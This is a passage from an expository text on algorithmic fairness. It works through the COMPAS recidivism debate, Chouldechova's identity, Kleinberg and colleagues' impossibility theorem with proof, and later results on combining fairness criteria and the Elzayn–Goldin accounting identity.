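A second reply came from three criminal-justice researchers. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, complained that ProPublica had ignored the established standards for detecting bias in educational tests. They applied what was essentially Cleary's method to 5,278 of the defendants, using logistic regression because the outcome was yes or no. After allowing for age and sex, they found no significant racial difference in the slope or the intercept of the relationship between score and rearrest. The rates within each risk category were also fairly close:

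| COMPAS category | Black defendants who reoffended | White defendants who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 35% | 29% |
| Medium (5–7) | 56% | 53% |
| High (8–10) | 75% | 73% |

The match was even closer at some individual scores. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, reported that 61% of Black and 60% of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

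The two sides also disagreed about method. ProPublica had run a regression that predicted who would get a medium or high score from race, age, sex, criminal history, the current charge and whether the person later reoffended. It found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get such a score than otherwise similar white defendants. Flores and colleagues, who had predicted outcome from score instead, thought ProPublica had confused its independent and dependent variables, since a later arrest can't influence an earlier score. But it is legitimate to compare the scores of people with the same outcome, and as in the pay discrimination cases, the two analyses can give conflicting results even if nobody has made a mistake.

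Northpointe and Flores and colleagues also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones, but the disparity remained when ProPublica flagged only scores of 8 or more. The false positive rates were then 16% for Black and 5% for white defendants, a larger ratio than before. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cutoffs.

Another objection was that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation, whereas the defendants in the data were awaiting trial. If so, that is a good reason to criticize how Broward County used the scales, but it doesn't make the error rates any more equal.

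### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that the two findings were connected. Consider a group of N people with base rate p. The number of true positives is the TPR times the number of people with a positive outcome:

TP = (1 − FNR) × p × N

The PPV fixes how many false positives come with them. If it is 80%, there is one false positive for every four true positives. In general,

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

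The FPR is the number of false positives divided by the (1 − p) × N people with a negative outcome, so

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. Their FPRs can then be equal only if p/(1 − p) is also the same, which means the groups have equal base rates.

The hiring example shows how large the effect can be. Under rule 2, the employer gives up rule 1's equal error rates and keeps both the PPV and the TPR at 80% in each group, as in the earlier case that satisfied Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's models at once. The base rates are still 50% and 20%, so the identity gives

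- group 1: FPR = 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%
- group 2: FPR = 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%

| Rule 2 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, would succeed | 400 | 160 |
| Hired, would not succeed | 100 | 40 |
| Rejected, would succeed | 100 | 40 |
| Rejected, would not succeed | 400 | 760 |

The FPR is lower in group 2 for two reasons. First, fewer of its members would succeed, so the employer makes fewer good hires and, at the same PPV, fewer bad ones (40 instead of 100). Second, those bad hires come from a larger pool of people who would not succeed (800 instead of 500). An applicant who would fail at the job is therefore four times as likely to be hired in group 1 as in group 2.

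The one exception is when the PPV is 100% in both groups. Nobody then gets a positive decision by mistake, so both FPRs are zero, whatever the base rates. An employer that hired only people who were certain to succeed could have equal PPVs, TPRs and FPRs while still rejecting many good applicants. Real predictions hardly ever reach a PPV of 100%, and COMPAS did not, since about four in ten of the people it flagged did not reoffend.

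### Applying the identity to COMPAS

In the Broward data, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If COMPAS's PPV and FNR for Black defendants had matched its values for white defendants, the FPR would have been 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. By this decomposition, the difference in base rates accounts for about 15 of the 21 percentage points between the groups' FPRs. The rest arises because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended, compared with 52% of the white defendants who did. This raised the FPR for Black defendants by more than their slightly higher PPV lowered it.

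The identity also explains a mistake in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*. ProPublica pointed out that the likelihood ratio, which is the TPR divided by the FPR, was lower for Black defendants (1.61) than for white defendants (2.23). It took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. ProPublica's own table shows the reverse, 59% against 63%. One can rearrange the identity to see why:

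PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of reoffending, and Black defendants started from higher odds. The odds for flagged Black defendants were 1.06 × 1.61 = 1.70, or a 63% chance of reoffending. For flagged white defendants they were 0.65 × 2.23 = 1.45, or 59%. If two groups start from different odds but have the same PPV, their likelihood ratios must differ, so at least one of the error rates must differ too.

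Equalizing the error rates pushes the PPVs apart. ProPublica's late-2016 follow-up, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, describes how Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. The PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. Keeping the PPVs equal while lowering the FPR for Black defendants to that of white defendants would have a much larger drawback, because COMPAS would have to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend.

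Predictive parity alone does not determine which group has the higher FPR. A group with a high base rate can have a low FPR if the tool misses enough of its positive cases. In the Washington Post, Corbett-Davies and colleagues assumed a stronger condition, that reoffending rates are equal across races among flagged defendants and also among unflagged ones. Under that condition, the group with the higher base rate must have a larger share of its members flagged and also a larger share of its non-reoffenders flagged, which means a higher FPR.

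COMPAS did not quite meet this stronger condition, and meeting it would have made the error rates more unequal. Across both races, 62% of flagged defendants and 32% of the others reoffended. To match those rates within each race, COMPAS would have had to flag 65% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants. The FPRs would then have been 51% and 16%, instead of 45% and 23%.

### Three conditions on a score

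Chouldechova's identity is about yes-or-no decisions, but the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, his student Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan showed that the conflict remains when judges are given the score itself and no cutoff. When Kleinberg first heard about the COMPAS debate, he hoped to design a score that would reduce the false findings and keep the predictive value. "We thought, can we fix it?" he told ProPublica. After working through the Broward data, the three concluded that they couldn't, and set out to prove why.

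Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider any method that gives people scores between 0 and 1. They ask for three things:

- **Calibration within groups.** In each group, a share s of the people with score s have a positive outcome.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups.
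- **Balance for the negative class.** People with a negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions are weaker than error-rate parity for scores because they require only the average scores to match, not the whole distribution. If the averages can't match, error-rate parity is also impossible.

The hiring test that gives calibrated scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 fails both balance conditions:

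| Average score | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Those who would succeed | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Those who would not | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Good applicants from group 2 score much lower on average than good applicants from group 1. Applicants who would fail also score lower if they come from group 2, which helps the employer reject them.

### The proof

The proof needs only a little algebra:

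1. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate p. If 100 people have a score of 0.7, their scores add up to 70, and 70 of them have a positive outcome. Adding up over all the scores gives the number of positive outcomes in the whole group.
2. Let y be the average score of people with a positive outcome and x the average score of people with a negative outcome. The group's average score is then p × y + (1 − p) × x, and by step 1 this equals p.
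3. Solving for x gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p).
4. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y. If their base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, so the equation in step 3 can hold for both groups only if 1 − y = 0. Hence y = 1 and x = 0.

Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with a positive outcome must have a score of exactly 1 and everyone with a negative outcome must have a score of exactly 0, which means the score predicts perfectly.

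In the hiring example, the equation is x = 1 − y for group 1 and x = (1 − y)/4 for group 2. If good applicants average 0.76 in both groups, applicants who would fail must average 0.24 in group 1 and 0.06 in group 2. This gap between the groups shrinks as prediction improves, but it disappears only when the test is perfect.

The proof applies to any method of calculating scores, whether or not it uses randomness or takes a person's group into account. Adding or removing race as a model input therefore does not get around the theorem.

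### The two exceptions

The first exception is perfect prediction, which is possible only if the available information determines every person's outcome. If two people have identical records but only one reoffends, no score based on those records can be perfect.

The second exception is equal base rates. The equation in step 3 is then the same for both groups, so a calibrated score that meets one balance condition also meets the other. Giving everyone the common base rate as their score always meets all three conditions, but such a score is useless for choosing between people.

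Equal base rates do not guarantee that a useful score will meet the conditions. Suppose half of each group would succeed, and a test gives calibrated scores to both groups. Everyone in group 1 gets 0.9 or 0.1, but the test predicts less well in group 2, where everyone gets 0.6 or 0.4. Applicants who would succeed then average 0.82 in group 1 and 0.52 in group 2. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if everyone with the same features must get the same score, deciding whether any informative score meets all three conditions is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

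### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real scores never meet such conditions exactly, so Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. Let ε be the largest proportional error allowed in each condition, such as 0.01 for 1%. If a score meets all three conditions to within ε, then one of two things must be true. Either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the people with a positive outcome average at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

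f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

With a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105, so either the base rates must be within 10.5 percentage points of each other or people with a positive outcome must have an average score of at least 0.895.

This bound is quite loose. With a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) is 0.32, which puts no restriction on groups whose base rates are 12 points apart, as in the Broward data. The exact equation shows that the conflict is still substantial at ordinary levels of accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score gave people who reoffend an average of 0.6 in both races. With the Broward base rates, people who do not reoffend would then average 0.42 if they were Black and 0.26 if they were white.

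### Human judges

The theorem applies to human judgement as well as to formulas. A judge who only says "release" or "detain" sorts defendants into two bins. If the share who would reoffend in each bin is the same for both races, that share can serve as the bin's calibrated score. The theorem then implies that if base rates differ and the judge sometimes errs, error rates must differ between the races. Replacing COMPAS with a judge's intuition would leave this constraint in place and make violations of calibration or equal error rates harder to measure.

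Some evidence suggests that people's predictions show the same pattern. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* describes a study in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with human participants. Both had a false positive rate of close to 40% for Black defendants and below 30% for white defendants, and neither got more than about 65% of predictions right. Different base rates and prejudice could each produce a gap in this direction, so we can't tell from the error rates alone whether the participants were prejudiced.

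### The theorem does not clear COMPAS

The researchers proved that an imperfect score must fail at least one of the three conditions when base rates differ. The headline of ProPublica's follow-up overstated this result by claiming that bias in risk scores is mathematically inevitable. Whether failing a particular condition amounts to bias is a separate question. ProPublica also wrote that four groups of scholars had independently reached the same conclusion. One of the four was Hardt and colleagues, whose method equalizes error rates without requiring calibration.

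Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend any of the conditions over the others, and one of their examples suggests that a test can violate a condition even when no doctor has treated either group badly. Suppose 4% of women and 2% of men carry a disease, and a calibrated test gives carriers of both sexes an average risk of 80%. Healthy women will then have an average estimated risk of 0.8% and healthy men 0.4%.

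Some inequality in COMPAS's error rates was unavoidable given roughly equal PPVs, but that is not enough to defend the tool, because Northpointe may still have chosen its inputs badly. The bank that scored people only by zip code also had calibrated scores, and its unequal error rates would fit the identity too. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black as for white defendants. They were still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The remaining difference might reflect other legitimate predictors of risk or a flaw in the tool, but outsiders could not find out which because Northpointe kept its formula secret. Broward County officials said at the end of 2016 that they had not changed how they used the scores.

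### Base rates can be wrong, and can change

The theorem takes the base rates as given, but the ones used in the COMPAS dispute were wrong even as rates of rearrest. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that, among defendants who entered the data after April 1, 2014, ProPublica had dropped those without a new arrest but kept the 998 who had one. It had less than two years of records for these defendants, so it should have dropped them all. Keeping the 998 made reoffending look more common than it was. Researchers had reused the dataset for three years, apparently without pointing out the error.

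| | Black: original | Black: corrected | White: original | White: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| FPR | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The FPR does not change, because it depends only on people who did not reoffend. The FNR barely changes, because the 998 extra people had much the same scores as the other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore holds despite its mistake. Northpointe's is slightly weaker, since the gap between the PPVs grows from 4 to 6 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. The base rates still differ by about 13 points, so the conflict remains.

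Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending probably did. In the earlier example, where the groups reoffend equally often but police arrest twice as many people in one of them, no imperfect score could meet all three conditions for arrests, but some score could meet them for actual reoffending because the true base rates are equal. A court with only arrest records cannot tell whether the groups reoffend equally often.

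Even an accurate base rate applies only to a particular outcome, place and period. In their sample of the Broward data, Flores and colleagues found base rates of 52% for Black and 39% for white defendants for all offences, but 21% and 12% for violent offences. *Bias in the Machine?* (2026) argues that base rates will differ in any society with structural racial inequality in policing. If that is right, changes in policing could narrow the gap between base rates and weaken the conflict, which no adjustment to the score can do.

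## Which other combinations are possible

The 2016 theorems do not cover statistical parity. When base rates differ, no useful test can fully satisfy statistical parity together with either error-rate parity or sufficiency, and only a perfect test can fully satisfy both error-rate parity and sufficiency. One-sided criteria, such as equal true positive rates, are much easier to combine.

Which combinations are possible depends mostly on how many numbers in each group's confusion table can vary. Once we know a group's size and base rate, only two can, such as the true positives and the false positives. An employer can therefore usually make two rates equal across groups, but the base rates then determine all the others. Error-rate parity and sufficiency each require two equal rates, while statistical parity for decisions requires one.

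### Statistical parity and error-rate parity

The proof starts from the identity for the selection rate:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

difference in selection rates = difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. In the second case, applicants who would succeed are no more likely to be hired than applicants who would fail, so the employer does no better than choosing at random.

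In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove this for yes-or-no decisions and illustrate it with an imaginary bank that preselects mortgage applications. The applicants are 6,000 people with long careers, 33% of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, 10% of whom would.

| Rule | TPR: experienced / young | FPR: experienced / young | Selection rate: experienced / young |
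|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| B | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| C | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |

Only rule A satisfies both criteria, and the bank could do just as well by choosing at random. Rule C shows that statistical parity is compatible with equal TPRs alone.

When an agency uses profiling to choose people for investigation, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights expects it to compare each group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Requiring these shares to match is the same as requiring statistical parity. Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, want agencies to check whether base rates differ between groups before relying on statistical parity. This is good advice but hard to follow, because agencies often use statistical parity when they don't know the outcomes.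 Investigating a random sample of people would let them estimate the base rates.

The proof applies only to a yes-or-no outcome. With three levels of performance, a useful rule can satisfy both criteria. Suppose an employer hires 20% of low performers, 50% of middling ones and 80% of high performers in both groups. If group 1 is 20% low, 60% middling and 20% high, and group 2 is 40% low, 20% middling and 40% high, the employer hires 50% of each group. Group 2's additional high performers offset its additional low performers.

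### Statistical parity and sufficiency

To compare statistical parity with sufficiency, split each group by decision instead of by outcome. The people with a positive outcome are either selected or rejected, so

p = selection rate × PPV + (1 − selection rate) × FOR

If the selection rate, the PPV and the FOR are all equal across groups, the base rates must be equal too. This holds even for a perfect test, because it selects each group at its base rate.

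The same reasoning works for scores and for any kind of outcome. If two groups have the same mix of scores, and people with the same score have the same distribution of outcomes in both groups, then the groups have the same overall distribution of outcomes.

Smola and Smola credit Barocas and colleagues with identifying both of these conflicts for scores. Barocas and colleagues also proved that error-rate parity conflicts with sufficiency if every combination of group, score and outcome can occur. Smola and Smola dropped that assumption and showed that, for a yes-or-no outcome, the two conditions conflict unless the score reveals everyone's outcome.

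### Combining one-sided criteria

With 1,000 applicants in each group and base rates of 50% and 20%, an employer could in principle satisfy any of these pairs:

| Equal across groups | Hired from groups 1 / 2 | Shared rates | A rate that differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and PPV (rule 2) | 500 / 200 | 80% and 80% | FPR: 20% / 5% |
| Selection rate and PPV | 200 / 200 | 20% and 80% | TPR: 32% / 80% |
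| Selection rate and TPR | 400 / 400 | 40% and 60% | FPR: 20% / 35% |
| Selection rate and FPR | 200 / 200 | 20% and 5% | TPR: 35% / 80% |

In the second row, 160 of the 200 people hired from each group succeed. But group 1 has 500 applicants who would succeed and group 2 has only 200, so a good applicant's chance of being hired is 32% in group 1 and 80% in group 2.

Whether an employer can reach such numbers depends on its test and its number of vacancies. With the calibrated test that gives scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, an employer with 100 vacancies could hire 50 people who score 0.9 from each group, for equal selection rates and a PPV of 90% in both. With 400 vacancies, it would have to hire 200 people from each group to keep selection rates equal. The highest PPV it could then reach in group 2 is 60%, by hiring all 200 applicants who score at least 0.5. To match that PPV in group 1, it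 would have to hire 150 of the 200 applicants who score 0.5 and only 50 of the 400 who score 0.9, rejecting the other 350.

According to *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, Pleiss and colleagues showed in 2017 that a calibrated score can also meet a single error-rate condition, but that doing so essentially means randomizing some predictions.

A calibrated score can also produce equal TPRs and FPRs at a particular cutoff. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) gives one example, and rule 1 gives another. If the employer reports the test result as a score of 0.8 or 0.2 in group 1 and 0.5 or 0.06 in group 2, the scores are calibrated within both groups. A common cutoff of 0.4 reproduces rule 1's decisions, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in each group. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' result, because applicants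 who would succeed still have average scores of 0.68 in group 1 and 0.41 in group 2. Raising the cutoff to 0.6 would exclude everyone in group 2.

### Weaker forms of calibration

Someone who thinks fairness requires a score to mean the same thing in every group, but not to be accurate, might hope that a condition weaker than calibration is compatible with equal error rates.

Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, examined whether equalised odds can hold together with base rate tracking, a condition Eva proposed in 2022. Base rate tracking requires the gap between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group. A test that gives group 1 an average of 0.6 and group 2 an average of 0.3 satisfies it if their base rates are 0.5 and 0.2, because the test overestimates both groups by 0.1. Calibrated scores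 always satisfy it because their gap is zero in every group.

The conflict remains. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' proof, let y be the average score of people with a positive outcome and x that of people with a negative one. Then

average score − base rate = x − p × (x + 1 − y)

If both groups have the same x, y and gap, either their base rates are equal or x + 1 − y is zero. The second case requires x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

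Stewart and colleagues state the same result for the ratio of average score to base rate, but omit the proof. The result as stated is not quite right. If everyone with a negative outcome scores 0 and everyone with a positive one scores 0.5, the average score in every group is half the base rate and both balance conditions hold, yet the score is not perfect by their definition. This exception makes little practical difference, because it requires that everyone with a negative outcome score 0. For decisions, the ratio is Thorndike's "selected ÷ successful", which *The impossibility of “fairness”* (2017) calls "equal calibration", and the exception is a rule with no false positives.

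Sufficiency without calibration has a similar loophole. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) gives an example in which everyone with a positive outcome scores 0.8 and everyone else scores 0.75. These scores satisfy both sufficiency and error-rate parity whatever the base rates, but only because they reveal every outcome. A rule that always predicts the wrong outcome also satisfies both, since its predictions reveal the outcomes just as fully.

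Nielsen and Stewart looked for a form of calibration weak enough to avoid the conflict. They proposed "spanning", which requires a group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. This rules out a tool that rates every member of a group as riskier than the group's average, and imperfect scores can satisfy both spanning and full error-rate parity. But any yes-or-no rule that selects some members of each group and rejects others also satisfies spanning, if we treat the decisions as scores of 1 and 0. Nielsen and Stewart accept that the condition is weak and don't claim that it is enough for fairness.

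### The full map

The table assumes that base rates differ and that the outcome is yes or no.

| Combination | Can both hold? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity and error-rate parity | Only if the score or decision is unrelated to the outcome | Barocas and colleagues; Bargh and colleagues for decisions |
| Statistical parity and sufficiency | Never | Barocas and colleagues |
| Error-rate parity and sufficiency | Only if the score reveals every outcome | Barocas and colleagues; Smola and Smola |
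| Calibration within groups and both balance conditions | Only if the score is perfect | Kleinberg and colleagues |
| Base rate tracking and both balance conditions | Only if the score is perfect | Stewart and colleagues |
| Error-rate parity and predictive parity | Only with no false positives or no true positives | Chouldechova |
| Error-rate parity and Thorndike's ratio | Only with no false positives | Follows from the selection-rate identity |
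| Calibrated score and one error-rate condition | Yes | Pleiss and colleagues |
| Calibrated score and equal error rates at one cutoff | Yes, for some scores | *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* |
| Equal TPRs and predictive parity | Yes, but FPRs differ unless there are no false positives | Chouldechova's identity |
| Statistical parity and predictive parity | Yes, but TPRs differ | Follows from the PPV identity |
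| Statistical parity and equal TPRs | Yes, but FPRs differ | Bargh and colleagues |

### The Pokémon theorem

A regulator could choose a compatible set of criteria and approve any model that satisfies them. But if two groups' data differ, the model will still violate some other fairness criterion. Smola and Smola's "Pokémon theorem" shows this for any finite list of criteria, even when base rates are equal.

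A criterion here compares the average of some quantity in the two groups, such as a test score or the share of people above a cutoff. Suppose 25% of group 1 score 400 on a test, 50% score 500 and 25% score 600, while in group 2 the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. Both groups average 500, so the test satisfies a list that contains only "equal average scores". But a cutoff of 550 selects 25% of group 1 and 40% of group 2.

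Adding equal selection at 550 to the list would force the groups to have identical distributions on this test, because two such criteria are enough when there are only three possible scores. When the data can take more values, even a longer list can fail to guarantee identical distributions. Ten criteria put ten equations on the shares of a group at each value, and the requirement that the shares add up to 100% is an eleventh. With 12 possible values, the group's mix can therefore always be changed without affecting any of the ten criteria. Real data on people usually have far more than 12 possible values.

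An infinite list of conditions can guarantee a fairness definition in full. For example, equal selection rates at every cutoff guarantee statistical parity for the score. But using such lists to guarantee two of the three families brings back the earlier conflicts.

The theorem is correct, but it does not support Smola and Smola's broader claim that no finite checklist can certify fairness. The violated criterion can be the average of any function of people's data, including one that nobody has a reason to care about. Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application. An auditor who cares only about five rates at one cutoff can check all five.

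Their experiments suggest that the missed differences can be substantial. They compared men and women in US census income data, Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and white and non-white people in California income data. For each dataset, they picked the criteria that captured the most variation in the data as a whole, then measured how much of the difference between the groups remained. Reducing the squared difference to a tenth of its original size took 12 criteria for the census data, 2 for COMPAS and 30 for California. Even after they matched the groups exactly on the average of every feature, a statistical test could still tell them apart in all three datasets.

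### A lower bound on the gaps

Smola and Smola also calculated how large the gaps must be when statistical parity and error-rate parity hold only approximately. For yes-or-no decisions,

selection-rate gap + larger error-rate gap ≥ base-rate gap × (TPR − FPR)

The "larger error-rate gap" is the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR, and the bound holds with either group's TPR − FPR. The bound follows from the selection-rate identity, in which the difference in selection rates equals the base-rate gap times one group's TPR − FPR, plus a weighted average of the differences in TPR and FPR. If the selection-rate gap is smaller than the first term, the differences in TPR and FPR must make up the rest.

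Rule 1 meets the bound exactly, since 0.18 + 0 = 0.3 × 0.6. The bank's rule C has equal selection rates and an FPR gap of 15.6 points, slightly above the required minimum of 14.

COMPAS is far above the bound. In ProPublica's original data, the selection-rate gap was 24 points and the FPR gap 21, for a total of 45. With a base-rate gap of 12 points and a TPR − FPR of at most 0.29, the minimum was about 3.5 points, so the conflict between these two criteria explains very little of the disparity. However, bringing COMPAS close to the bound would have required different cutoffs for Black and white defendants and less equal PPVs.

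The result also limits "fair representation learning", in which developers transform the data to hide people's group before training models on it. All models trained on the transformed data will satisfy both criteria only if the data themselves do. If base rates differ, such data contain no information about the outcome. Smola and Smola tested three of these methods on their datasets. All three stayed within the bound, as is mathematically necessary, but most versions had larger gaps than their accuracy required.

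Randomized cutoffs for each group, like those of Hardt and colleagues, came closer. The table shows the largest TPR − FPR each group could reach on its own, the largest they could reach with equal error rates, and the selection-rate gap the bound then implies.

| Data | Base-rate gap | Best TPR − FPR in the two groups | Best with equal error rates | Implied selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
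| Census incomes | 19.9 points | 0.63 and 0.73 | 0.63 | 12.6 points |
| COMPAS | 13.2 points | 0.37 and 0.31 | 0.31 | 4.0 points |
| California incomes | 8.6 points | 0.64 and 0.64 | 0.64 | 5.5 points |

In all 30 runs, the best result with equal error rates matched the best possible for the group that was harder to predict, so equalizing the rates made predictions worse only for the other group, as in the hiring example. For people whose data was not used to fit the method, the combined gaps were 1.09 times the minimum for the census data and 1.005 times for California. They were 1.87 times the minimum for COMPAS, but the sample was too small to tell whether this was due to chance.

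### Outcomes on a continuous scale

Many outcomes, such as grades or income, are matters of degree. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives an example with a continuous outcome in which calibration and balance both hold, even though the groups' average outcomes differ and the score is imperfect.

In their example, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score is 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. Group 1 makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half, group and outcome are unrelated.

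- The score is calibrated. People who score 0.25 have an average outcome of 0.25 in both groups, and people who score 0.75 have an average outcome of 0.75.
- The score is balanced. Two people with the same outcome are in the same half, so they have the same score.
- The average outcome is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2.

More generally, this works if the score is the best prediction of the outcome from a set of features that meets two conditions. Once the features are known, also knowing a person's group doesn't help predict the outcome, and once the outcome is known, it doesn't help predict the features.

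Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the impossibility returns when two other conditions both hold. The first is that a group's share of the population never reverses direction as the outcome rises. The example meets this condition, since group 1's share only goes up. The second is that the average score never changes by more than the outcome does. The example violates this condition, because the score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 between people whose outcomes are just below and just above one half.

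Ordinary predictions are unlikely to behave like that. The score always puts people in the correct half, so it perfectly predicts "success" if that means an outcome above 0.5, and perfect prediction was already an exception. With a pass mark of 0.75, the advantage disappears, because among people who fall short, 82% of group 1 and 5% of group 2 have the higher score. Continuous outcomes usually lead to the same conflict as yes-or-no ones, as Darlington's formulas and the pay discrimination cases show.

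A similar conflict arises when the decision is a choice among several services. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, studied homeless households that could receive emergency shelter, transitional housing or rapid rehousing. One measure is how much better off a household is than under its worst option, and another is how far it falls short of its best. The two add up to the difference between the household's best and worst options, so both can be equal across groups on average only if that difference is too. In records from one regional system, the actual assignments favoured households with children by one measure and households without children by the other.

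## How much has to be given up: approximate, partial and staged solutions

The impossibility theorems rule out closing every gap between groups, but they don't give the size of the gaps that must remain. Elzayn and Goldin found an equation that does this for calibration and balance. They call it an accounting identity, and it applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

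miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group make-up

Miscalibration is the outcome rate in group 1 minus the rate in group 2 among people with the same score. Imbalance is the average score in group 1 minus the average in group 2 among people with the same outcome. To add these gaps up, one first multiplies each by the share of all people who have that score or outcome, then by group 1's share of those people and by group 2's. A gap therefore counts most where there are many people and both groups are well represented.

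On the right-hand side, the mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome. The difference in group make-up is group 1's share of the people with a positive outcome minus its share of the people with a negative one. In the hiring example, 500 of the 700 applicants who would succeed are in group 1, as are 500 of the 1,300 who would not, so the difference is 0.71 − 0.38 = 0.33.

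Elzayn and Goldin call the product on the right the "total unfairness budget". A developer who keeps accuracy the same can move unfairness between the terms on the left but can't change their sum.

### Where the identity comes from

If we code group 1 as 1 and group 2 as 0, the covariance between group and any other quantity measures the gap between the groups' averages. When the groups are equally large, the covariance is a quarter of that gap.

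1. Split the covariance between outcome and group into a part within each score and a part between scores. The part within scores is the miscalibration term. The part between scores equals the covariance between score and group, because the average outcome at each score equals the score. Hence miscalibration = Cov(Y, G) − Cov(S, G).
2. Now split Cov(S, G) by outcome. The part within outcomes is the imbalance term. The rest is (y − x) × Cov(Y, G), where y and x are the average scores of people with positive and negative outcomes.
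3. Adding the two results gives miscalibration + imbalance = (1 − (y − x)) × Cov(Y, G).
4. For a calibrated score, 1 − (y − x) equals the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome. Cov(Y, G) equals that variance times the difference in group make-up. The variance cancels, which leaves the identity.

If both terms on the left are zero, either the score is perfect or the base rates are equal, as Kleinberg and colleagues proved.

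One can apply the identity to a yes-or-no decision by giving everyone selected the overall PPV as a score and everyone rejected the overall FOR. Under rule 1, the hiring rule with equal error rates, these scores are 0.68 and 0.12. The gap between the groups is 30 points in success rates but only 10 in average scores, and a quarter of the 20-point discrepancy between these gaps is about 0.05. The table also covers rule 2 (equal PPVs and TPRs), the calibrated test (scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1) and the COMPAS flags in ProPublica's original data.

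| | Mean squared error | Budget | Miscalibration | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.150 | 0.0496 | 0.0496 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0.118 | 0.0391 | 0.0231 | 0.0160 |
| Calibrated test | 0.118 | 0.0389 | 0 | 0.0389 |
| COMPAS flags | 0.226 | 0.0263 | 0.0116 | 0.0147 |

Rule 2 is somewhat miscalibrated despite its equal PPVs, because 20% of rejected applicants in group 1 would have succeeded, compared with 5% in group 2. COMPAS predicts much less accurately than any of the hiring rules but has the smallest budget, because the racial make-up of people who reoffended and people who didn't differs by only 12 points. Its unfairness is split roughly evenly between the kind ProPublica complained about and the kind Northpointe cared about.

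### Why a small budget can hide large gaps

The terms on the left can be positive or negative, so a gap that favours group 1 can cancel one that favours group 2. In the earlier test with equal base rates, everyone in group 1 scores 0.9 or 0.1 and everyone in group 2 scores 0.6 or 0.4. Applicants who would succeed score 0.30 higher on average in group 1 than in group 2, and applicants who would fail score 0.30 lower. The budget is zero and the two gaps cancel exactly, but a good applicant from group 2 can still object that similar applicants in group 1 score higher on average.

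Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge this, but it weakens their conclusion that accuracy and fairness are complements. A more accurate score has a smaller net total, but some of the gaps in that total may have grown. If the outcome is continuous, greater accuracy can increase the budget.

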